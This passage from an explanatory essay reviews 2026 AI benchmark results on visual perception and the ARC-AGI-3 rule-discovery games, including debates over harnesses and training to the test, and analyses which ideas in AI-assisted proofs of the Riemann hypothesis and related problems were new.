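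General ability does not explain the scores well either. *State Beyond Appearance* (2026) tested models on clean images of clocks. The small open model Molmo2-8B came within one minute of the right time on 39.4% of the images, while Google's much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 22.0%. Gemini's average error was about an hour, twice that of Molmo2-8B. Molmo2-8B's advantage is specific to clocks or to fine visual detail.

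### Scores from autumn 2026

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, on 2,876 visual questions in November. The researchers kept only questions that three people had answered correctly, then removed those that were easy for models. GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6% of the 2,876 questions at least once in three tries.

GPT-6 Astra improved enormously over GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, at following lines, but much less at counting. Developers' own results also show large gains within a single generation in other visual skills: finding items in screenshots and reading printed music (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*), and reading charts (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*).

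| Skill | Source | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following lines | Su and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, 28.0% | GPT-6 Astra, 84.0% |
| Recognizing shapes | Su and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, 61.9% | GPT-6 Astra, 89.9% |
| Counting | Su and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, 10.7% | GPT-6 Astra, 27.5% |
| Finding items on a screen | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, 76.9% | GPT-6 Astra, 92.7% |
| Reading printed music (scale of 0 to 1) | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.19 | GPT-6 Astra, 0.84 |
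| Reading charts | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1, 44.8% | Claude Fable 5.2, 73.4% |

The line-following test probably has only about 25 questions, since all eight models' scores on it are multiples of 4%. But a rise from 28% to 84% is still far too large to be due to chance. The ropes in ActiveVision may be harder to follow than these lines, but a model that has improved this much would probably do better on them than GPT-5.5 did.

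GPT-6 Astra's counting score of 27.5% is also not an estimate of how often it counts correctly in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that models found difficult. One question has 106 rings of a particular color, and GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 on its three tries. Counting a hundred rings takes a person no special skill, but it does take patience. The human annotators could zoom in on the original image, while the models worked from one fixed view.

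A wide gap between people and AI systems also remains on questions about what a scene implies. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 522 questions about photographs and silent video clips, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars or why someone stopped running after a bus. People answered 93.1% correctly and GPT-6 Astra 53.6%. Without the pictures and clips, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6%, so it got a good deal of information from them.

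### Failing to see or failing to reason

Giving a model tools for extracting facts from an image is one way to separate the two kinds of failure. The tools should help little if the model has not understood the task or cannot work out a method. Zhang and colleagues let three models write and run their own image-processing programs on the ActiveVision items and look at the images these programs produced.

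| Model | Solved without tools | Solved with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 of 85 (3.5%) | 43 of 85 (50.6%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 of 85 (10.6%) | 32 of 85 (37.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 of 85 (2.4%) | 21 of 85 (24.7%) |

Fable 5 solved 40 more items with tools than without them, using the same weights. It must have interpreted those tasks well enough to write working programs for them, so its failures on these items without tools were mostly errors of visual perception.

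The items that remained unsolved are harder to interpret. Tools helped most with comparing shapes, which a program can do by cutting out one shape and measuring it against the others. They helped much less with following paths, where GPT-5.5 solved one of 25 items and Fable 5 solved ten. None of the three models counted the tangled loops correctly. Human engineers also find it difficult to write a program that follows a rope through shadows and crossings, so failing at it does not show that a model cannot reason about ropes.

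Guo and colleagues tested a simpler kind of help on 388 of their questions, using software that lets a model crop, enlarge and re-examine an image. Scores rose by 4.9 to 20.5 points, depending on the model and the software. The largest gains came with far more computation, over 42,000 tokens of reasoning per question, so the extra reasoning may have contributed. But re-examining the image probably accounts for much of the improvement, because more reasoning without tools had brought small and uneven gains on the same test. On one type of question, GPT-6 Astra's score fell by 14 points when the researchers raised its reasoning effort by one level.

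Closer inspection reduced some kinds of error but barely changed others. Across the four combinations of model and software, failures from overlooking a decisive clue fell from 154 to 110. Failures from misreading depth, as when a model takes two things that overlap in the picture to be next to each other in the scene, went from 102 to 101. Enlarging a flat image cannot restore the lost third dimension, as Guo and colleagues explain, but people answered from the same flat images, so the images must have contained clues to depth that the models did not use properly.

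Guo and colleagues also sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to misperceiving something visible, 41% to missing something the scene only implied, such as a motive or a hidden object, and 5% to faulty deduction after the model had the facts right. These shares depend partly on how the researchers chose their questions. They left out calculation and specialist knowledge, which kept the number of faulty deductions down. Misperception was still the largest cause even though they also rejected questions that could be answered just by seeing the scene more clearly. The 41% is open to dispute, because most people would call working out a motive from someone's behavior a kind of reasoning.

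Limits of the visual input can also come from the training distribution, because an encoder is a trained network and what it preserves depends on the images it learned from. Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* mentions two possible reasons for errors with clocks: training data may contain too few pictures of them, and the positions of the hands are hard to describe in words. Most watches in online pictures also show 10:10, because sellers think it looks attractive. A clock at 6:50 may therefore be out-of-distribution as an image, even though the rule for reading it is the same. If this is the cause, wrong answers should cluster around 10:10, and training on clocks set to every time of day should remove much of the problem.

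Expectations from training can also override what is in the picture. Su and colleagues showed models a speech bubble containing the misspelled word "cirto". GPT-6 Astra and three other models each read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three tries. The encoder may have blurred the letters, or the language model may have received them correctly and replaced them with a more likely word. The answers alone don't show which part failed. Because each model gave the same wrong answer every time, repeating the question would not have exposed the error.

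These visual failures are weak evidence against creative leaps, because the rule for following a rope is familiar and the models could often write a program that carried out a similar rule. They bear more directly on reliability, because a model that sees poorly also has trouble checking its own work. In one ActiveVision maze, Claude's program treated a shadowed hedge as an open path and drew a route through it. Claude then looked at the picture with the route marked on it, judged that the line never crossed a hedge, and gave the wrong answer.

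## Unfamiliar games with unstated rules

ARC-AGI-3, the set of gamelike puzzles that François Chollet and his colleagues released in March 2026, requires models to work out each game's rules and goal by playing, without being told either. Models receive each board as text, so a weak image encoder does not hold them back. By contrast, models that lose track of a rope in a picture have usually interpreted the task correctly.

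### Intelligence as efficiency

The puzzles are based on Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills rather than existing skill, because enough practice can produce skill in almost any system that learns. Suppose two players become equally good at a new card game, one after ten hands and the other after ten million. A test of skill would rate them equal, but by Chollet's definition the first player is far more intelligent.

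To measure efficiency, a tester must decide which resource to count. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded to run these tests, considers data, time, computation and risk in its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and chooses to count the actions a player takes in an unfamiliar game. Actions are easy to count for both people and machines. They also reflect data and risk, since each one gives the player another observation and another chance to lose. But the measure leaves out computation, so a model can reason for an hour before each move without lowering its score.

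ARC Prize's technical report also calls "jagged intelligence" an imprecise description. It argues that models reason well about a subject if they have enough knowledge of it and if their answers can be checked exactly, so their strengths follow their training. Karpathy explains the "spikes" near checkable subjects in much the same way. ARC Prize adds that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of a subject. This overstates the difference, because people also reason better about familiar things, but it explains the choice of test. A game with no familiar content should show how well a model reasons without such knowledge.

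### How the games work

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, in up to 16 colors. The player has up to five keys, an undo key and the ability to click on a cell. The game waits for each move. The first level is easy and introduces the controls. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

In the game code-named cd82, for example, the board shows a target picture and a container. One key rotates the container and another dips it in paint. The player has to work out that the aim is to copy the target, and that the container must face the right way before it goes into the paint.

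The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Players need to know only very basic things, such as that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. To check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether one program could solve both. If that program was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

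ARC Prize published 25 of the 135 games. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so practice on the public games should help less with them.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't show that a typical player can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official play logs that the average tester scored 48%, which conflicts with Alberto's claim in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%.

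### How the scoring works

For each level, ARC Prize compares the number of actions an AI system took with a human baseline, roughly the median among the people who finished that level:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Because the ratio of baseline actions to the system's actions is squared, blind trial and error scores almost nothing. When the test came out, the ratio was capped at 1 and the baseline was the second-best of ten players, as The Decoder reported. An April revision changed the baseline to the median and raised the cap to 1.15, so a system that beats people on one level can make up for slight inefficiency on another. The score for a whole game still cannot exceed 100%.

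Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, and an unfinished level scores zero. To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions as people need. On the official leaderboard, the run in the example would therefore end after 50 of its 100 actions, with a zero for that level.

The overall score depends on which levels a model finishes and how many actions it takes compared with people, so it is not the share of games won. A model could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than people, or by matching people on levels worth 62.7% of the total and failing the rest.

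### From below 1% to 100% in nine months

In March every frontier model scored below 1%. Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5%, according to Alberto, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. On July 24, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the model scored 30.2% and finished five public games that no model had beaten before. On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for that model, 62.7% and 99.9%. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports the results that ARC Prize released on December 4.

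The table's two columns of scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The common harness treats every company's model alike. The Provider Adapter lets a model use the memory features its own developer built.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Common harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
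| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

### What went wrong in the spring

The early failures are useful because ARC Prize recorded what the models wrote as they played. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, its staff wrote out the correct strategy for each public game. AI coding tools then compared these strategies with the models' reasoning in 160 runs, and a person checked the findings.

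The most common error was noticing what an action did without working out how it fit into the game. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had seen by its fourth step that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another applied paint. It never used these facts to plan to turn the container toward the target and then dip it, and it scored zero.

Models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training. In their reasoning, they mentioned Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and several others. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes GPT-5.5 as writing that ls20, a game about combinations of keys, "could be more like 'Breakout,'" an arcade game with a paddle and a wall of bricks. After a false analogy like this, a model wasted its moves looking for things that weren't in the game.

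The remaining error was winning a level with a wrong account of its rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions based on a wrong theory that a click teleported its character, and the level was forgiving enough for this to work. The next level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking the targets and never recovered.

Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right theory but less likely to use it. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 described the mirror effect and then moved on to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

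These runs are better evidence that models struggle with new rules than a miscounted picture is, because the models often observed the relevant facts and still didn't find the rule. The evidence on GPT-5.5 is less direct. It did not return its reasoning under the normal test conditions, so ARC Prize analyzed runs in a special mode that asked for more explanation. Its indecision may have come partly from the harness. According to OpenAI's later account, the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, which would make the model likely to reconsider ideas it had already ruled out, such as that the game was Tetris.

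### Astra's compact rules

GPT-6 Astra kept much more precise notes. ARC Prize found that the model turned each game into a short symbolic description of where things were, how they affected one another and what to do next. In a game with mechanisms that change length, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The first number in each instruction identifies a mechanism by its color. Another note, "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)", recorded where to click for three controls.

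Notes like these connect an action, its effect and the next goal, which the models in the spring had failed to do. They are also short, so a lot fits in a limited memory. But they may be a result of understanding the game as much as a cause of it, since a player who has worked out the rules can write better notes. The technique was also not unique to Astra. Claude Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra in July and written its own equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

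With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage in efficiency even after AI systems learned to finish the games. Instead, frontier models mostly either fail to find the rules or find them and then play about as efficiently as people.

Astra was more efficient than people in its use of actions, but not in its use of money. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. Under Chollet's general definition, either actions or money could count as the resource.

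Astra's success shows that a model can find rules it has not been told. It is weaker evidence of a creative leap, because designers wrote those rules and gave every game a fixed way to win. Finding such rules is exploration in Boden's terms, and ARC Prize says the games lack the open-endedness of the real world. It plans a successor, ARC-AGI-4, that is meant to test invention.

### What a model remembers between moves

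A model's weights stay fixed while it plays, so what it learns on one move can affect the next only if the harness includes that information in the model's input. The choice of harness therefore matters a great deal in games whose rules the model must discover.

OpenAI made this case on July 29, five days after Opus 5 took the lead. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% had puzzled the company, because the same model had solved an old problem in mathematics and finished the game Pokémon FireRed. Its researchers looked at the recorded attempts and blamed two features of the official harness. One was that it discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them.

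The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold at most about 42 full boards. In a long game, the model therefore lost the early moves from which it had learned the controls.

OpenAI kept the model's private reasoning from move to move and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarizes the model's history when it gets too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been. Both scores came from the same weights, so new training cannot explain the difference. OpenAI also pointed out that it trains and sells its models with their reasoning retained, so the official harness tested GPT-5.6 Sol under conditions its customers would not normally meet.

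The 38.3% can't be fairly compared with Opus 5's 30.2%, as some coverage did, because OpenAI used the public games and Opus 5's score came from the harder semi-private ones. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set.

In his reply, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted settings that a company had developed for other purposes and offered to all its customers. He conceded that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but said he could accept that if testers reported the settings and the cost.

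ARC Prize now publishes scores from both kinds of harness. Under the common one, which it calls Standard, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves private reasoning and uses compaction. Astra's results at six levels of reasoning effort show how much this changes:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
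| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra did almost as well at the lowest reasoning effort setting as at the highest. In the Standard harness, raising effort above the low setting brought large gains, perhaps because the model had to work out so much again on each move. Oddly, it scored almost 18 points higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

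ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it treats all companies alike and because a future general intelligence should be able to play from its own notes. Choosing what to write down is a useful skill, but the human testers did not have to forget their thoughts after every move, so the Provider Adapter gives a fairer comparison with people. The 36-point gap at maximum effort, 62.7% against 98.6%, also matters to anyone deploying a model, because a model may learn a new task well in its developer's own product and badly in software that discards its reasoning.

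### Harnesses that help find the rules

Chollet's objection to special harnesses goes back to an experiment before the launch. Researchers at Duke University built a harness when they had access to only three games, and ARC Prize then tried it on the full public set. In a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In BP35, the model scored 0% with or without it.

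ARC Prize's technical report presents this as proof that success on games a harness builder has seen does not carry over to unseen ones. The example doesn't quite fit, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the Duke team had worked with. It shows that a harness can transfer extremely well to one new game and not at all to another, which is still a good reason to distrust an average from a few public games. ARC Prize made its point more directly by releasing a harness that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human moves.

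Later harnesses did not contain solutions, but they did give the model a method. *Schema* (2026) describes one of the best known, which has a model write a program that imitates the game. As *PRO-LONG* (2026) explains, the method has several steps:

1. The model plays some moves and records the boards that result.
2. It writes a function that takes a board and an action and predicts the next board.
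3. A tool runs this function on the recorded moves and reports any wrong predictions, which the model uses to correct its rules.
4. Once the function is accurate, a search program uses it to look for a winning sequence, trying all short plans before longer ones.
5. The model plays the plan in the real game.

This check is effective against the errors seen in the spring, because a false theory about what a click does will sooner or later predict the wrong board. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) illustrates this with an earlier agent that kept its memory in ordinary prose, which can't be run against the record to test whether it is true, as a program can. But the check only covers moves already recorded. In the first level of ka59, the teleporting theory might have agreed with all of them, and only new moves could have refuted it.

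The method also suits the scoring rule, which counts only actions sent to the real game. A system can therefore try thousands of moves in its own copy without affecting its score. People can imagine moves too, but not nearly as many.

*PRO-LONG* tested a simpler method, which stores the complete history of a game and lets the model search it with code. Its first author, Alexis Fox, had also worked on the Duke harness. On the public games, the method matched or beat the best earlier results, in a comparison that included Schema, with a sixth to a quarter as many tokens. So a model does not need Schema's fixed procedure to do well. It may still need something like a simulator, because according to *Schema*, agents using PRO-LONG sometimes built one without being told to.

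The harness can greatly affect a model's score. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games in a harness with instructions to write and test a model of each game, compared with 13.3% in ARC Prize's own test. OpenAI's two memory settings had already raised its score to 38.3%. Better memory alone could therefore produce roughly a third of the improvement, and much of the rest probably came from the instructions and the ability to run code. The harness designers supplied the method of investigation, but the model still had to discover each game's rules.

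Newer models need less of this help. When ARC Prize ran Astra in the PRO-LONG harness, Astra built its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols, and used another to compare its predictions with the board. ARC Prize had predicted in its technical report in the spring that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up inside the models, as step-by-step reasoning had.

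### A new ability or practice for the test

A model could do well on ARC-AGI-3 because it has become better at handling novelty, or because its developer trained it on many games of the same type. The semi-private games rule out simple copying of public solutions, but a model could still practice on thousands of similar games and learn to check for mirrors, keys and moving parts as soon as it sees a colored grid.

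This had probably happened with the earlier ARC tests. While solving one of their puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", using the numbers that ARC files assign to those colors. ARC Prize had not told it the name of the test or the color code. The technical report also describes how a developer could generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them, keep the solutions that pass an automatic check, and train on the reasoning.

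Opus 5 raised the same suspicion because Anthropic developed it after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. It scored 43.4, statistically tied with Claude Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, though it had beaten Anthropic's Fable models by about ten points on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reports that its improvement over Opus 4.8 was also much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

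In one of Ning's games, which used common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before it made a move. It couldn't have learned them by experimenting in the game, so it must have recognized the type of puzzle. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below the older Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on games of a particular genre, although Witness cannot show what data Anthropic used.

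Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, answered that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games while trailing far behind overall. And the puzzle with familiar mechanics might not test novelty at all. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. The two accounts are compatible, since training for games like those in ARC-AGI-3 could produce a large gain on that test and a smaller one on similar tests.

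The ARC Prize competition shows how far a system can get by preparing for the format, without a frontier model. Entrants submitted systems that had to run offline, and ARC Prize scored them on games that only a small circle had seen. Faisal reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, reached 72.56%, though the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. According to ARC Prize, in the middle of the year the team was using a small open model that wrote and ran its own code, and had found that hand-crafted tools made it worse. So even a specialized system did better when it worked out its own methods. The competition used a different private set of games and different compute limits, so its scores can't be used to compare Tufa Labs with the commercial models.

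The case for a broad gain is stronger for Astra than it was for Opus 5, because Astra solved nearly all of a private set that ARC Prize had designed to differ from the public games. But the score counts only the actions a model takes after a game begins. In the example of the card players, it would include the ten hands but not any earlier practice. Chollet's definition requires counting that practice too, and developers have not published how many similar games their models played in training. Private tests in other formats, such as Witness, are the best substitute, but no Witness scores seem to be available for Astra or later models.

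## What AI discoveries in mathematics show about originality

Open problems in mathematics are a better place to look for creative leaps than the games in ARC-AGI-3, because the designers of those games knew how to win each one. Nobody knows the solution to an open problem, or even whether existing methods can reach it. To judge whether the ideas in a proof are new, mathematicians have to read it and trace those ideas back to earlier work.

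Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* dates the run of AI results in mathematics from May 2026, when an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first time a language model had solved a somewhat famous problem. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September and released 706 results at once in October. Levent Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

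### A counterexample and a fluid

CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that in July Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller formulated in 1939. The conjecture concerns maps made of polynomials, such as the rule that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches area or volume near each point. Keller conjectured that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first. In the example, the determinant is 1 everywhere, and the rule that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes the map.

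One map is enough to refute this. Anyone can check it by computing the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place, which means the map can't be reversed. The map is certainly a discovery, but we can learn little about originality from it, because it would look the same whether Claude had an insight into polynomials or tried a very large number of candidates.

More is known about the ideas behind the work on Navier–Stokes. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the open problem was whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can break down in a finite time. Alpöge had worked on it for a year with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Computational Complexity (2026) notes that they built on a program that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. So in this case, people had already chosen the general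 strategy.

OpenAI was the first to present a Navier–Stokes solution, but it had a hint. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, rumors spread at the end of August that Anthropic was about to solve one or two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million reward each. On September 1, OpenAI began using a powerful model and millions of dollars' worth of computing on a number of problems, and it presented its solution a week later. Such a rumor helps people decide where to spend their effort because it suggests that a solution is within reach, though it contains no mathematics. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

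### What Riemann conjectured

The zeta function starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, where s is a complex number, a point on a plane with a horizontal "real" part and a vertical "imaginary" part. The sum settles to a value only when the real part is greater than 1, but there is exactly one smooth way to extend the function to every other point except s = 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros lie on the vertical line where the real part is 1/2. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) mentions a database of more than 103 billion of these other zeros, all on that line. Because there are infinitely many, no such list could prove the hypothesis.

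The position of the zeros limits how irregular the primes can be. Number theorists often study the primes through the von Mangoldt sum, which adds log p for every power of a prime p up to some limit X. The total is close to X. If no zero has a real part greater than θ, then, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors,

error ≤ X^θ

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the claim that this holds for some θ below 1. For most of the problem's history, nobody could prove it. An OpenAI preprint dated September 30, 2026 reached θ = 7/8. The later *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using $\mathbb Q[i]$* (2026), which cites the preprint, works with θ = 599/600.

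| Result | θ | Rough limit on the error for X = 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Proof using Q[i] | 599/600 | 955 billion |
| OpenAI, September | 7/8 | 32 billion |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1/2 | 1 million |

Any number below 1 would have been a sensation a few months earlier, even though the first line of the table looks useless in practice. The table also shows how much stronger the Riemann hypothesis is than the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

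### Two earlier attempts

Claude had already tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the summer. According to Anthropic, the attempt produced an improved bound concerning the zeros, and Claude offered to write it up. The resulting paper, Claude (2026), uses, among other tools, the explicit formula (an old identity that links the zeros to the primes) and Sylvester's law of inertia (a nineteenth-century theorem about quadratic expressions). The theorem implies, for instance, that however you rewrite x² − y² as a combination of squares in two new variables, one square will have a plus sign and the other a minus sign.

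Both tools were more than a century old, so any novelty was in how Claude used them. A note on the first page credits the argument to Claude. According to the note, Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, while Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another Anthropic mathematician, studied the result and put it in context.

OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis was a far larger advance, and it came with a 199-page explanation written by an AI. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had never expected to see the result in his lifetime. But when researchers analyzed the proof, they found many familiar ideas. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Keating says it uses "a lot of things that people had toyed with" but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together.

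If Keating is right, a model can astonish experts by combining ideas they already had. Whether that counts as a creative leap depends on how unfamiliar the combination was. His three explanations for why people had missed it have different implications. A lack of courage would mean that mathematicians had seen the route and thought it hopeless, while a lack of foresight would mean that they had not seen where it led.

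### How the Riemann proof works

Mathematicians proved a related statement decades ago for number systems with finitely many elements, in which arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock. The task there is to limit the number of solutions, N, that an equation can have. A method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 constructs a polynomial that is zero at every solution, with multiplicity m, which means that each solution counts as a root m times. Counted this way, a nonzero polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, so

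m × N ≤ D, and therefore N ≤ D / m

If the polynomial has degree 1,000 and multiplicity 20 at each solution, for example, there can be at most 50 solutions.

This method has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. You can recognize a polynomial's repeated root by taking a derivative. For example, 3 is a double root of (x − 3)² because the polynomial and its derivative are both zero there. Whole numbers have no derivative. In a note accompanying his proof, Alpöge calls the proof a descendant of Stepanov's argument and says that multiplicity is hard to find over the integers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes the note at length.

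The proof replaces it with something that behaves similarly. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo broke the core argument into 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a central idea in his account is that the proof constructs objects that must be highly divisible but can't be very large. These demands conflict. For example, a positive whole number divisible by 2¹⁰ can't be smaller than 1,024. The proof uses this conflict to get the bound on the primes.

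The proof constructs these objects using theta lifts. A theta lift is an established operation on automorphic forms, which are functions with a very large number of symmetries. It turns a form with one group of symmetries into a form with another. Alpöge writes that he and Claude were considering a chain of such lifts, each of which would imitate a unit of multiplicity. Claude then suggested that for a von Mangoldt sum up to X, the chain should have length √X, a detail Alpöge expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". For the primes up to a million, the chain would have about a thousand lifts.

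A six-page note by Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, helps separate this step from the rest. As MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) explains, Holtz takes a filtered version of the von Mangoldt sum and samples it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. She multiplies the sample at j⁴ by 4j³, roughly the distance to the next fourth power. If the running total stays below a certain ceiling, the Riemann hypothesis must be true, because any zero off the line would make the total swing above it.

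Holtz proves this implication using only results that were in the literature before November 20. She doesn't prove that the total stays below the ceiling, which is the hard part and needs the chain of theta lifts. Known tools are enough to turn the hypothesis into an inequality about primes, so the most original ideas are probably in the proof of that inequality.

Siniša Slijepčević of the University of Zagreb reached a similar view from reading the code. Over four days, his team used several dozen AI agents, with hundreds of prompts from mathematicians, to turn the proof into an ordinary article. He says in srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* that at least ten summaries of the basic ideas appeared within a day of the announcement, but that they covered only 15 to 20% of the proof. The key technical idea was the exact construction of what he calls the theta tower, and he thinks the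 most valuable mathematics is hidden there.

### Which parts were new

The main ingredients can be sorted by origin, using what Alpöge and Slijepčević have said about them.

| Ingredient | Where it came from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting a count by multiplicity | Stepanov's work on finite number systems | Adapted |
| Theta lifts | Established theory of automorphic forms | Known |
| Results behind some key steps | Marko Tadić and Goran Muić | Known |
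| Fourier-analytic ideas | A simpler "toy" problem | New, according to Alpöge |
| A chain of √X theta lifts | Claude, according to Alpöge | New use of a known tool |

The chain is easier to understand when compared with Stepanov's method, where the most useful multiplicity is also about the square root of the size of the number system. If each lift stands for one unit of multiplicity, the analogy suggests a chain of length √X. Alpöge seems to have thought so too, because he asks "what else could it be?" right after reporting the suggestion. But many good ideas look inevitable afterward, and number theorists knew both Stepanov's argument and theta lifts for decades without proposing anything like this.

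Claude may have built partly on another company's work. Alpöge's timeline begins on October 6 with an OpenAI announcement about a "Stepanov determinant", and OpenAI announced its proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis the same day. The earlier mathematics against which Claude's originality is judged may therefore include ideas that an OpenAI model had produced only weeks before.

At first glance, Keating thought the proof used "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof. James Maynard, a Fields medalist at Oxford, said it was too early to tell how much was a conceptual breakthrough and how much came from existing techniques. Both spoke within days of the release, before anyone had a full account of the argument. Most of the parts identified since then are known or adapted, but the step that joins them was far outside normal practice.

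### What Alpöge contributed

Alpöge had wanted to solve the Riemann hypothesis since childhood and had a doctorate in mathematics from Princeton. He worked on it with an internal version of Claude from October 6 to November 16. By his own account, he came up with the plan to combine two ideas from the toy problem and found the more general setting in which they might work. After that, he said, Claude "far outpaced" him.

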